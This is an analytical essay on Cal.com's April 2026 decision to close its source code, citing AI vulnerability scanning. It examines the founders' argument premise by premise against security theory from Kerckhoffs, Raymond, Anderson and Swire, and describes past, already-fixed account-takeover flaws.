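# Cal.com's argument that AI attackers make open-source code a security liability

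## What Cal.com did in April 2026

Cal.com is a company whose main product, also called Cal.com, lets people book meetings online. For about five years, the company let anyone read the product's source code, the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do, but it stopped on 14 April 2026. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, co-founder and chief executive Bailey Pumfleet (2026) gave security as the only reason, saying that AI tools can now search public code for vulnerabilities, the flaws that let someone do what a system should prevent.

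Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, change and share under a public licence. Only the owner of closed-source software, and those the owner authorises, may read its code. Many programmers have long held that open code is safer because more people can check it, and Cal.com had said so too.

### The product and the data behind it

A Cal.com user shares a link, a visitor picks a time that suits both of them, and the meeting appears in both calendars. It also handles team scheduling, recurring meetings and payments, and has more than 100 integrations with other services, according to longform.social. Cal.com is free for individuals, and Mann, in *Cal.com*, lists a team plan at $15 per user per month and a plan for larger organisations at $37. Pumfleet founded the company with Peer Richelsen, and investors had put in at least $32.4 million by June 2025, according to the review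 site "is it really FOSS?", in *Cal.com*. Cal.com was large for an open project. Corbridge, in *Update #47*, put it at nearly 1,000 contributors and over 40,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, where most open projects keep their code.

Cal.com runs its product as a hosted web application, which means the software is on the provider's servers and customers reach it through a browser or an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. A hairdresser who takes appointments through a Cal.com page never receives the server code. The alternative is self-hosting, or running a copy on one's own servers. A clinic that self-hosts its booking software has to install each fix itself.

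A calendar tool can be a worthwhile target because it collects a good deal of data. According to *Subprocessors*, Cal.com's list of the outside firms that process customer data for it, Amazon Web Services stores account, booking, billing and support records, as well as recordings and transcripts of video calls. Twilio delivers text-message reminders and handles the phone numbers and message contents. Another supplier keeps short-lived copies of users' free and busy times. Card numbers go straight to the payment firms' own checkout pages.

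Cal.com needs a token to add meetings to someone's Google or Microsoft calendar. The token is a credential that lets Cal.com act on that calendar without the owner's password, and a stolen one can expose data that Cal.com itself does not store. *Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings* (Underhill, 2026) says an intruder who took over an account would gain these tokens, along with calendar integrations, API keys and the full booking history.

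### Licences before the closure

The project began as Calendso, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the code with almost no conditions. As the project grew, the founders worried that a large technology company would take the code and sell it as a rival service. Pumfleet announced a move to the GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) in *Changing to AGPLv3 and introducing the Enterprise Edition*. The AGPL requires anyone who alters the software and runs it as a service for others to publish the altered code.

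In the same post he announced that Cal.com would publish its enterprise features, such as company-wide login, in a separate folder under a commercial licence. Anyone could read that code, but the terms, which Mann quotes, required a paid subscription to run it in production. So this part of the code was never open source in the sense above. It is usually called "source-available", the word Puac also used in *Changelog* in April 2026 when telling customers what the commercial edition had been until then. When *Is it really FOSS?* reviewed the project in June 2025, the AGPL code also appeared to depend on the commercial code and did not work without it, though the reviewers add that they have no legal training.

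The boundary hardly mattered to an attacker, who could read the code in both parts. Pumfleet argued in April 2026 that open-source code had become a security liability, but he had earlier written that opening the enterprise folder "improves the security as researchers can peer-review code" that Cal.com had previously kept closed.

### The flaws of January 2026

Three months before the closure, news came out that the security firm Gecko Security had found serious vulnerabilities in Cal.com's hosted service. Underhill describes how they worked. The worst was in the sign-up page for people joining an organisation. When someone signed up through an invitation link, the software should have checked whether the email address already belonged to any Cal.com user. Under certain conditions, it checked only the inviting organisation's members. If the address belonged to a user outside that organisation,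 the software replaced that user's password with the new one and moved the account into the inviting organisation.

That faulty check is the vulnerability. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. In this one, an attacker could create an organisation, generate an invitation link, enter the victim's email address with a password of their choice, and log in as the victim. The victim would get no warning and would notice only that their old password no longer worked. Gecko showed that the attack succeeded. Cal.com fixed the flaw, and Underhill knew of no public evidence that anyone had used it for harm.

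Gecko also found that parts of the booking API did not check permissions, so any logged-in user could read or delete anyone else's bookings. This kind of failure is called an access-control flaw, and it illustrates the two ways people look for vulnerabilities.

White-box testing means looking for flaws with access to the source code. A white-box tester would read the function that fetches a booking and notice that it never checks whether the person asking owns the booking. Black-box testing uses only the running system. A black-box tester would open two accounts, make a booking with the first, and request it while logged in as the second. If the system returns the booking's details, it has the flaw. Both testers can find this flaw, but the white-box tester has to read a lot of code and the black-box tester has to guess which requests are worth trying.

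In January, GCVE's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), an entry in a public register of vulnerabilities, described another account-takeover flaw, this time in how Cal.com kept track of who was logged in. An attacker could gain full access to another person's account by supplying that person's email address at the right moment. The flaw affected every version from 3.1.6 until Cal.com fixed it in 6.0.7.

### The week of the closure

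Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose AI model from Anthropic that is particularly good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public (Willison, 2026). Through *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company restricted access to a dozen launch partners and some 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

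The closure followed a week later. Vaughan-Nichols, who covered the story for ZDNET, reported that the move was a response to modern AI tools in general, not to Mythos. In remarks to him that appear in Slashdot's *Cal.com Is Going Closed Source Because of AI*, Pumfleet named Claude Opus, an Anthropic model already on general sale. But in a conference session that May, transcribed in apenwarr's *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (2026), Pumfleet said that Mythos "scared us all a little bit" and that, without access to it, he had no good way to defend against it.

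Anthropic has since loosened the restriction only in part. In June it replaced the preview and began selling the same underlying model to everyone as Fable, with safeguards that route some requests on topics such as cybersecurity to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The version without those safeguards, now Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is still available only to organisations that the company has vetted.

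On 13 April, according to WhyOps, Cal.com published a guest post on its blog by Huzaifa Ahmad, head of the security firm Hex Security, about AI finding vulnerabilities faster than teams can fix them. Pumfleet's announcement came the next day. Cal.com moved its production code, which runs the commercial service, into a private repository and released a reduced version to the public as Cal.diy. Pumfleet wrote that he hoped to return to open source one day, and he told ZDNET that the company would do so if the situation changed.

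Williams explains in *Moving to closed-source* how the engineers carried out the split. In the private repository they kept a branch, a parallel line of the code, that followed the public version change for change. They compared that branch with the production code to identify the commercial features, removed them, made sure the automated checks still passed, and renamed the public repository from calcom/cal.com to calcom/cal.diy. Because Cal.diy is the old public project under a new name, its page still lists more than 16,000 recorded changes, and anyone, including attackers, can study a good deal of the earlier code there.

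Puac told customers of the hosted service that their accounts would stay as they were and that this was "primarily a license change only". Companies that host the enterprise edition themselves were to receive invitations to the private repository. Some paying customers can therefore still read the production code, although the public cannot. This group is probably small, because Mann gives 30 users as the minimum for a paid self-hosting licence.

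### Cal.diy

Cal.com released Cal.diy under the MIT licence, the permissive one with which the project had started. It keeps the core scheduling logic, the booking pages, the app store and the second version of the API. Williams lists what the engineers took out:

- organisations and teams, including team booking and the permission system that decides which member may do what
- routing forms, which direct a visitor to the right host, and the Salesforce routing that goes with them
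- workflows, which send reminders and follow-up messages automatically
- instant booking, and phone calls by an AI agent
- attributes and segments, with which a company sorts and filters its members
- single sign-on through the SAML standard, which lets employees log in with their company account
- the analytics dashboards
- the audit log of bookings, and the tool with which an administrator can act as another user
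- the first version of the API
- assorted screens for licences, billing and compliance documents

The January sign-up flaw was in the code for inviting people to organisations, which is on this list. New versions of that code are no longer public.

In a notice at the top of the repository page, Cal.com describes Cal.diy as "strictly recommended for personal, non-production use" and tells users to proceed at their own risk. No hosted version exists, so users have to run and patch it themselves. Former Cal.com interns maintain it, while the company's own engineers work on the commercial product. FOSS Force, a news site about free software, thought it looked "a whole lot like crippleware". OpenAlternative, a directory of open-source programs, calls it a solid setup for personal scheduling but not a drop-in replacement for the commercial product.

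How closely the private code still resembles the public code is harder to establish. It matters because a flaw found in Cal.diy may also exist in the commercial service. Pumfleet says the production code has "significantly diverged", with "major rewrites of core systems like authentication and data handling". Authentication checks who a user is, and data handling presumably includes deciding which records the user can see. The January flaws were in these two areas.

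Williams describes the separation somewhat differently. He says it "comes down to commercial and enterprise features" and does not mention any rewrites. He also says that while the two repositories ran side by side, engineers who fixed a vulnerability in one copied the fix to the other. His examples include a missing permission check in an internal API and a protection for when a user connects an outside account. Copying a fix is easy only where the two codebases are still similar, so the overlap must have been large in those places at least. The two accounts can both be true if the rewrites were deep but confined to a few systems. Nobody outside the company and its invited customers can compare the codebases to check.

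After the closure, anyone with a browser can still open a Cal.com account and send requests to the service, so outsiders can still do black-box testing. They cannot do white-box testing of the current production code without a leak or an invitation. The closure's value as a defence depends on how much the source code helps in finding flaws. The source advantage, s, is the ratio of flaws a tester or attacker finds with the source code to flaws found without it, for the same effort. If an AI agent found six flaws overnight with the code and two without it, s would be 3. If s is close to 1, Cal.com gave up its open project for very little protection. The question is whether closing the source slows the discovery of flaws by AI in a hosted web application like this one, and by how much.

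## The argument, premise by premise

Pumfleet and Richelsen never set out their argument step by step, so anyone testing it has to piece it together from a blog post, remarks to ZDNET, a comment on a programmers' forum and a conference session.

### What the founders said

Pumfleet first argued that AI has made attacks easier. Breaking into an application used to take a skilled hacker and a lot of time, and people "don't have the time, attention, or patience to find everything". Now anyone can point an AI model at public code and have it search systematically. He compared open code to the blueprints of a vault and told ZDNET, in remarks that Slashdot reproduces, that there were now "100x more hackers studying the blueprint". He gave no source for the number, which is probably a figure of speech.

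Richelsen told ZDNET that open-source security "always relied on people to find and fix any problems", and that AI attackers were now taking advantage of open source's transparency. He was blunter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where he wrote that his neighbour's 16-year-old son could hack an open-source project in 15 minutes with $100 of credit for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

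Pumfleet also wrote that Cal.com had no reliable way of knowing what was secure, because start-ups now sell AI security scanners that each find different vulnerabilities. At Web Summit in May, according to apenwarr's transcript, he said that Claude and a GPT model will review the same code change differently, and that Cal.com could find no "single source of truth" on whether an application is safe.

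Cal.com could not use Mythos, and he also worried that a Chinese company might release an equally capable model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek had done with an earlier generation. He thought anyone able to run it could then attack almost any system, though governments might even things out through export controls or new laws. Fable went on general sale in June, so the complaint about access is now partly out of date.

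### The five premises

Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Open source was safe because people found flaws and fixed them.
2. AI has made it cheap to find flaws in code that anyone can read.
3. Attackers gain more from reading the code than defenders do.
4. Closing the code takes away much of what attackers gain.
5. The reduction in risk is worth more than whatever closing gives up.

The conclusion is that Cal.com should close its code, at least for now. The founders stated the first two premises outright but left the third unstated. They implied the fourth with the vault comparison, and Pumfleet wrote that closing the code would reduce the risk to customer data. They stated only part of the fifth.

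**Premise 1** is what Cal.com used to say about peer review. Richelsen's version omits that if people lack the patience to find every flaw, this was true of attackers as well as defenders. A flaw could sit in public code for years because few people were skilled enough to find it, and most of them had no reason to look. On this reading, openness was safe partly because attackers could not read everything, and cheap AI scanning removes that protection. This would be a stronger argument for the founders to use, since it holds even if volunteers were never very thorough.

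**Premise 2** does not depend on Mythos. According to Claw Times, Pumfleet told ZDNET "We saw this coming anyway", because earlier models could already find holes in open code. Yet Rentier Digital notes that Mythos found the one example in his post, a 27-year-old flaw in a BSD operating system. Even if his description is accurate, the example shows at most what attackers might be able to do later. Cal.com's April decision to close its code has to rest on what models on general sale could do then, so the fact that criminals could not get Mythos does not rebut its argument.

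The owner of the code can scan it too, so cheap scanning is not by itself a reason to close it. Several people on Hacker News asked Richelsen why Cal.com did not spend the $100 itself and fix what it found. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked Richelsen if he was worried that customers would hear "We are no longer confident in our own ability to secure your data".

**Premise 3** is the missing answer to those questions. The founders came closest to defending it with Pumfleet's point that scanners disagree. A defender has to find every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one. Suppose some code has 20 flaws, and each scan has a 30% chance of finding each flaw, independently of other scans. If Cal.com runs five scans and fixes everything they find, about three flaws remain, and an attacker who then runs a single scan has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If Cal.com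 runs ten scans first, the attacker's chance falls to 16%. These numbers are only an illustration, since real flaws are not equally easy to find and every release can add new ones. But disagreement between scanners probably hurts a defender much more after a few scans than after many.

Even so, this does not favour closing the code, because Cal.com's engineers can read it and have to find all the flaws whether it is open or closed. Closing it keeps the source from outside attackers, but also from outside defenders, meaning researchers, users and contributors who look for flaws and report them but do not work for the company. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether outside attackers get more from the source than outside defenders do.

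A commenter in another copy of the Hacker News discussion put this more clearly than either founder, writing that attackers who turn AI agents on open code have more to gain than "good samaritan defenders", and that Cal.com can still run its own audits in private. The claim about incentives is plausible, since stolen customer data is worth money and a volunteer may get only thanks. But the outcome also depends on how many attackers and defenders are looking, and how hard. The founders gave no figures for how many flaws outsiders had reported to them, or for how many attacks had begun with someone reading the code.

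**Premise 4** has two parts. The first is that attackers without the code find far fewer flaws, which is a claim about the source advantage, s. Closing the code cuts attackers' finds by a fraction of 1 − 1/s:

| Source advantage (s) | Cut in flaws found by attackers |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |

Cal.com quoted Huzaifa Ahmad of Hex Security, the guest author on its blog, as saying that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit" than closed ones. If "easier" means that attackers find 5 to 10 times as many flaws for the same effort, closing the source would prevent 80 to 90% of those finds. Slashdot reports the remark without any supporting measurement, and Ahmad's firm is in the security business.

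The vault comparison is misleading here because a burglar without blueprints cannot spend weeks trying the door, while a black-box tester can spend weeks probing the software. Sam Saffron, co-founder of Discourse, which makes open-source forum software, rejects premise 4 for roughly this reason. *Open Source Isn't Dead* (2026), a reply from Strix, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, does the same. Strix accepts that AI has changed the threat and disputes only that attackers need the code. Corbridge, who is more sympathetic, reads Cal.com as making the modest claim that outsiders can still find flaws in closed software, but that AI has much less to work with when it has to guess how the parts connect.

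The second part of premise 4 is that attackers cannot get the code some other way. The founders did not say this either. Pumfleet's point about the rewritten production code addresses the risk from the old code that is still public, but not the risk of a leak.

The founders' account is weakest on **Premise 5**. "We won't risk that for our love of open source", Pumfleet told ZDNET of his customers' data. That makes the choice sound like one between safety and sentiment, but closing the code may also make customers less safe in some ways, so it can be a mistake even if premises 3 and 4 are both true. Suppose that with the code open, attackers find ten flaws a year and outside defenders report six. Premise 3 seems to hold, since attackers are getting more out of the code. Now suppose Cal.com closes the code and s is 2, so attackers find five flaws instead of ten. If the outside defenders give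 up altogether, Cal.com also loses six reports a year. Whether its customers end up safer depends on how many of those six flaws its own staff would catch and how many the remaining attackers would find.

Pumfleet also told ZDNET, "We want to be a scheduling company, not a cybersecurity company". A company that keeps its code open has to keep scanning and fixing at the pace of the best attackers, and Cal.com would rather put that effort into its product. That is reasonable, but closing the code frees up the effort only if it slows attackers down. If it doesn't, Cal.com has to do the same security work with fewer people helping.

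### How much follows

The founders drew some conclusions from this argument that were much stronger than others, and much of the dispute that followed was about the strongest.

The weakest claim is that closing the code lowers Cal.com's own risk for now. Pumfleet concludes this in the post, but calls the move "not a perfect solution" and hopes to return to open source. Saffron summarizes the reasoning fairly in Discourse: attackers with AI can exploit readable code faster than its owner can harden or patch it, so the owner hides the code to gain time. On that view, closing the code only needs to delay attackers, and it is worth doing only if the company uses the delay to find and fix flaws in the code.

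Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale and shared the Web Summit stage with Pumfleet, gave a reason to think the danger might pass. In apenwarr's transcript, he says that most software has never had a security review and that AI can now examine every change, so code could become much harder to attack. If he is right, closing the code temporarily makes more sense than closing it permanently. Pumfleet has not said what would have to happen for Cal.com to reopen its code.

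The broader conclusion is that other companies should also close their code. According to Rentier Digital, Richelsen said that any open-source application is at risk and that all of its code, or at least the sensitive parts, should be made private. Ahmad predicted that companies with open code would have to choose between risking customer data and closing their code. Corbridge said his own firm, Secure Agentics, was weighing this choice for its first product. It could publish everything, scan the code thoroughly before publishing, or open everything except the part that handles customer data. He had not decided.

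This conclusion requires premises 3 to 5 to hold well beyond Cal.com, and they may not. A company with many outside researchers loses more by closing its code than one with few. A company that ships its software to customers hides less by closing, because attackers can take apart the working copy that customers receive. Richelsen's advice covers both kinds of company because it applies to "any open-source application", so it could be wrong for many others even if closing was right for Cal.com. The conclusion is easier to defend if it is limited to companies that run hosted web applications.

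Pumfleet posted "Open source is dead" on LinkedIn the day after the announcement, according to FOSS Force's *AI Pushes Cal.com to Shutter Open and Go Nonfree*. The five premises don't support that claim. The trade-offs are different for software libraries, the ready-made components that programmers build into their own products. As one Hacker News contributor pointed out, everyone who depends on an open library can share the cost of auditing it, while the owner of closed code pays alone. Cal.com itself depends on open components, including the web framework Next.js, and it published Cal.diy in the same week. The claim is best treated as a slogan. Several critics showed at length that it is false, but that does not show that Cal.com was wrong to close its code.

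### Was security a cover for business motives?

Many readers did not believe Cal.com's stated reason. Saffron, in Discourse, did not think the company was acting in bad faith, but he called the security argument "a convenient frame" for decisions about other concerns, mainly competition. Rivals can study an open product's design, and a well-funded one can copy the code and sell a hosted version at half the price. Another concern was governance, since open-source communities object to decisions and sometimes leave with a copy of the project. A third was pressure from investors, who ask why a company is giving away what they have just paid for.

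These pressures affect open-source companies in general, and Saffron offered no evidence that any of them had influenced Cal.com. He also has his own interest in the dispute, as the co-founder of a company that sells open-source software. People on Hacker News made more specific guesses, also without inside knowledge. Some thought Cal.com was failing to turn free users into paying ones. Others thought it feared that rivals would use AI to rewrite its code and escape the licence.

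Pumfleet's answer, in the remarks Slashdot quotes, was that the decision was "entirely around the vulnerability that open source introduces".

Critics most often cite the timing. One commenter, in a comment copied to Discourse's forum, argued that no company could prepare a blog post, a press release, a podcast and a new brand in the eight days after Mythos appeared, so Cal.com must have planned the move earlier. It probably did, but early planning fits either motive. Pumfleet had already denied that Mythos was the cause, and the company had reasons to worry about AI before April. WhyOps says that an AI security tool found the January account-takeover flaws, and Strix had been reporting further vulnerabilities to Cal.com for several weeks before the closure.

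Cal.com's finances give it some reason to want more revenue from its larger customers. *Calendly's 36x Edge Over Cal.com*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates Cal.com's annual revenue at $10 million in July 2026, against $349 million for its rival Calendly in 2024. Sacra's company profile says Cal.com's last disclosed valuation, $150 million, dates from April 2022. But the same profile puts revenue per employee at about $220,000, above the $168,000 of Chili Piper, a comparable scheduling company, so the business does not appear to be collapsing. And OSS Capital, which led Cal.com's first large funding round, specialises in open-source companies, so it would be an unlikely source of pressure on Cal.com to close its code.

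The features Cal.com left out of Cal.diy, such as team booking and single sign-on, are mostly ones that businesses pay for, so the choice looks commercial. Sacra's *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model* presents the closure as a way to steer large customers towards paid plans, and compares it with licence changes at the software companies HashiCorp, Elastic and Redis. The release of Cal.diy also slightly weakens the security explanation, because attackers can still read any code it shares with the commercial product. But Cal.com also moved the core code from the AGPL to the permissive MIT licence, and a company worried mainly about copycats would normally keep the AGPL's protection.

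A better argument for the founders' sincerity is that Cal.com hid its code instead of only changing the licence. A company that only wants to stop rivals and unpaid commercial use can change the licence and leave the code readable. FOSS Force describes this as the usual course when a company abandons open source, and Cal.com had already taken it with its enterprise features. Hiding the code is what one would expect from a company afraid of AI scanning. The inference is not certain, because a licence does little against someone who tells an AI tool to copy a feature and ignores the terms, so a company worried about copying might also hide its code. But an imitator can also work from the running product, which Cal.com has to show to anyone who wants to book a meeting.

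Closing the code also weakened one of the ways Cal.com won customers. Sacra's *Cal.com alienating its developer community* explains that engineers used to try the open version in their own systems and then ask their employers to pay for the hosted or enterprise one. On Hacker News, one customer said that two companies would cancel their subscriptions because openness was the only reason they had chosen Cal.com.

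The most direct testimony comes from Strix, which worked with Cal.com's engineers on the flaws it had reported and wrote that a "deep desire to keep their community safe" drove the decision. Strix thought the decision was wrong, so it was not defending its own view, but it sells security testing and had reason to stay on good terms with a possible customer. The evidence fits the view that Cal.com was sincerely worried about security and also found it commercially convenient to close its code, but it doesn't show which mattered more.

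The founders' motives matter less to whether closing the code works than the amount of argument about them suggests. Even if Pumfleet had wanted to close the code for years and used AI as an excuse, that would not change how many flaws an AI agent would find with the source, or how many it would find without it. Complete sincerity would not make premise 4 true either, and Strix's view is that the founders were sincere but mistaken.

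Cal.com's motives do matter for the claims that outsiders have to take on trust. Pumfleet said at Web Summit that the company had carried out "a bit of a risk assessment", but neither founder has described its results. His statement that the production code has diverged is just as hard to check. If Cal.com had commercial reasons to close, those statements deserve more caution, because it would have wanted them to be true. That caution doesn't apply to the cost of AI scanning or the size of s, because researchers can measure both without Cal.com's help.

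## When secrecy about code helps: the older theory

People debated two of the founders' premises long before AI could read code. Programmers have argued since the 1990s that open source is safe because people find and fix its flaws (premise 1). The claim that attackers gain more from reading the code than defenders do (premise 3) is part of a dispute about secrecy that began with military ciphers.

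### Kerckhoffs's principle

Critics of closed code often appeal to a rule against security through obscurity, which means keeping a system safe by hiding how it works. The rule goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist whose *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) set out six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble.

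Kerckhoffs meant the tables, code dictionaries and devices that many officers had to carry. The correspondents still had to keep the key to themselves and be able to change it. His objection was practical, because if too many people held the secret, the army could lose it in any engagement one of them took part in. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they liked.

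More generally, Petitcolas (2023) argues in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that any secret can leak, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. Cal.com's source code is a poor secret by this standard. The company's engineers need it, some self-hosting customers receive it, and after a leak the company could not replace it the way it can replace a password or calendar token.

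Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to build a system that stays secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Disclosure is harmless only if the system meets that requirement, and the flaws of January 2026 show that Cal.com's did not. Few large web applications can be sure that they do. Specialists can study a whole cipher for years, while a company like Cal.com keeps changing its code, and any change can add a flaw. The principle rules out secrecy as the main defence but does not settle whether secrecy is useful as an extra one.

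Kerckhoffs also disagreed with some authorities who held that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders in war soon lose their importance. He replied that some messages stay sensitive longer, and that an enemy who has worked out a key can instantly read every later message that uses it. A company that closes its code to gain time has a similar problem, because an unfixed flaw is as useful to an attacker in six months as it is today.

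### Many eyes

The best-known version of premise 1 comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997), which argued from the history of the open-source operating system Linux that "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". In the "cathedral" style of development, a few dedicated people examine the code for months before each release, whereas in the "bazaar", he wrote in the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, bugs become shallow quickly because a thousand keen co-developers work on every new version.

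Raymond was writing about bugs in general. Users have a reason to report an ordinary bug because it gets in their way, but a security flaw may bother nobody until an attacker uses it. Few honest users would ever have run into Cal.com's faulty sign-up check, so someone had to go looking for it.

Heartbleed is the usual example of the many-eyes claim failing. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that much of the web used for encryption. A missing length check let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or private keys. Few people were reviewing OpenSSL, and the faulty code was public for about two years before researchers reported the problem in April 2014.

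Heartbleed shows that the number of people who can read code is a bad measure of how many do. It doesn't show that a closed library would have been safer, since the same mistake could have remained in closed code for just as long. Cal.com's many contributors don't guarantee that its code was carefully reviewed either, because writing a feature is different from searching for flaws. Premise 1 has only ever been true of open projects that people actually reviewed.

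Cheap AI scanning makes Raymond's condition easier to meet. But owners, volunteers and criminals can all use it, so it matters who gains most from being able to read the code.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, argued that in an ideal world, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He presented the argument at a conference in Toulouse in his 2002 paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, and gave a fuller version in his 2005 paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*.

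He started from reliability growth theory, which predicts how software becomes more dependable as testers find and remove bugs. Suppose random tests hit bug number *i* at a rate Eᵢ. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* tests is then e^(−Eᵢt). Testers find the easy bugs early and are left with bugs that are harder and harder to find. Adding up the effect of all the remaining bugs, Anderson got a failure rate of about

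E ≈ K/t

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate. This fits an observation that engineers have made since a 1985 study of IBM mainframes: a large system that is to run for 100,000 hours between failures needs at least 100,000 hours of testing.

The chance of any one bug surviving falls exponentially, but the total falls slowly because bugs vary enormously in how hard they are to find. In the appendix to his paper, Anderson shows that K/t corresponds to having k/ε bugs at each rate ε, because ∫ε(k/ε)e^(−εt)dε = k/t. This means there are about as many bugs that take 10 to 100 hours to find as bugs that take 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on upwards, so testers who clear one group still face another of about the same size.

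Suppose each bug is λ times harder to find without the source. Anderson's λ corresponds to the source advantage, s, and the two are equal as long as the number of bugs found grows in proportion to effort. This is roughly true of an attacker who searches for much less time than the defenders have. If only the attackers lack the source, the failure rate drops to K/(λt). But if the defenders also did all their testing without it, their *t* hours were equivalent to only *t*/λ hours with it, so the two λs cancel and the failure rate is K/t again.

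Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. The table uses λ = 5, K = 1 and 10,000 hours of testing by the defenders.

| Who has the source | Defenders' testing, in hours with the source | Attacker's average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Nobody | 2,000 | 10,000 hours |
| Only the defenders | 10,000 | 50,000 hours |

Cal.com is hoping for the bottom row. Anderson knew that makers of closed software read their own code, and he took this into account. A large commercial product might have dozens of paid testers who work with the source for months before tens of thousands of outsiders try it without the source. Even if λ were 100, the outsiders would soon have done most of the useful testing, and the product would end up close to the middle row.

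That answer fits a mass-market product of 2002 better than it fits Cal.com. There is no sign that outsiders have tested Cal.com's service on a similar scale, while its own staff can run AI agents over the source at any time. If people with the source do most of the testing, λ no longer cancels and closing the code slows attackers down relative to defenders. The founders never made this argument, but it is a better defence of premise 3 than the ones they gave.

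### What breaks the tie

Anderson did not think real systems were ideal. His result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent, that testers find them at random and that someone fixes each one as soon as it turns up. He compared it to the economic theorem that different kinds of auction raise the same amount of money under ideal conditions. Real auctions don't, but the theorem is useful because people can use it to see which conditions to check.

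Timing is one of the conditions that fails. K/t describes software after long testing, and it may no longer hold when a new kind of attack appears. Researchers can read open code to see whether the attack applies, but they have to build test cases first for a closed product. The number of attackers can also jump. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany had no legal way to watch it and worked hard to break the encryption. Cheap AI scanning looks like both kinds of shock at once, and it arrived when open projects still had years of undiscovered flaws. This is a reason to close the code temporarily, but not permanently.

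The work of fixing flaws can also be a reason to keep code closed. If outside testers get the source, they find more flaws early on, and the vendor has to fix them all before the product is as reliable as it would have been with closed source. Anderson accepted that avoiding this work might sometimes be a good argument against openness. Pumfleet came close to this argument when he said that Cal.com did not want to be a cybersecurity company.

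Anderson thought that having a very large number of rare flaws mattered more. If a system has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, an attacker who needs only one will get in after about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, which leaves only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having found the one the attacker uses. Slowing the attacker down would therefore help much more than adding defenders, so closing the code would be the better choice. K/t would not apply, because testers would have found only a small fraction of the flaws.

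Other conditions favour openness. Programmers may write more carefully if they know that strangers will read their code, which would lower K. Vendors can also be slow to fix flaws that outsiders cannot see. Anderson's team had dealt with firms that shipped patches only under pressure such as television coverage, and one firm spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame.

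Obscurity can also leave flaws undiscovered for years. The processors that banks use to protect cash-machine PINs had existed for about 20 years, but few people outside the payment industry had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and by the time Anderson wrote, he considered the technology "largely ineffective".

He wanted data to settle which of these effects mattered most, and suggested studying code that had split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com created such a pair in April 2026, though an imperfect one, because Cal.diy lacks the commercial features and has different maintainers.

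### Swire on when disclosure helps

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, wanted to know why programmers and soldiers disagree about secrecy. Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire's 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps each side:

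| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

In these terms, Cal.com's argument is that AI has moved its code from the top row to the bottom one. That change alone does not justify full secrecy. If outside defenders still gain a lot from seeing the code, it belongs under information sharing, and its owner should show it to trusted people. Cal.com does some of this by inviting self-hosting enterprise customers into its private repository. It could also give the code to outside researchers under contract.

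In an early draft of *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) used a pit covered in leaves to explain why computers differ from military bases. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly once people know where it is. Secrecy loses its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell one another what they learned. All three are true of software that people can buy and run at home, where an attacker can start another copy if a hidden trap freezes the program.

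A hosted web application is a less clear case. *Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), a message on the Full Disclosure mailing list, records an exchange about this. Dave Aitel, who worked in computer security, had objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's system. Cal.com can limit requests and shut down suspicious accounts, but accounts are free for individuals, so an attacker still gets plenty of attempts.

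Open code weakens even that control, since an attacker can install a private copy and practise on it without Cal.com noticing. The vault comparison leaves out this benefit of closing the code. Swire thought surveillance should stay secret even where the rest of a system is open, because attackers often learn nothing about a camera they never see. A company could publish its application and keep only its rules for spotting suspicious behaviour secret.

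Swire also found that knowledge of attacks often spread slowly. Security experts told him that many attackers were "script kiddies" who followed written instructions and would be stuck if, say, step 23 failed. Obscurity gave some practical protection against them. AI models weaken that protection because they can often work out why a step failed, which makes unskilled attackers more dangerous to both open and closed software.

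The article's conclusion is more favourable to Cal.com than the usual slogan suggests. Disclosure helps most when many third parties use a system, the owner cannot disclose only to the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to install a fix. Secrecy works better when one authority knows who its defenders are and can install fixes itself. Cal.com's hosted service fits the second case because its engineers can fix it for every customer at once, while self-hosted software fits the first. Swire's model therefore supports the narrow version of the founders' argument but counts against Richelsen's advice to every open-source application.

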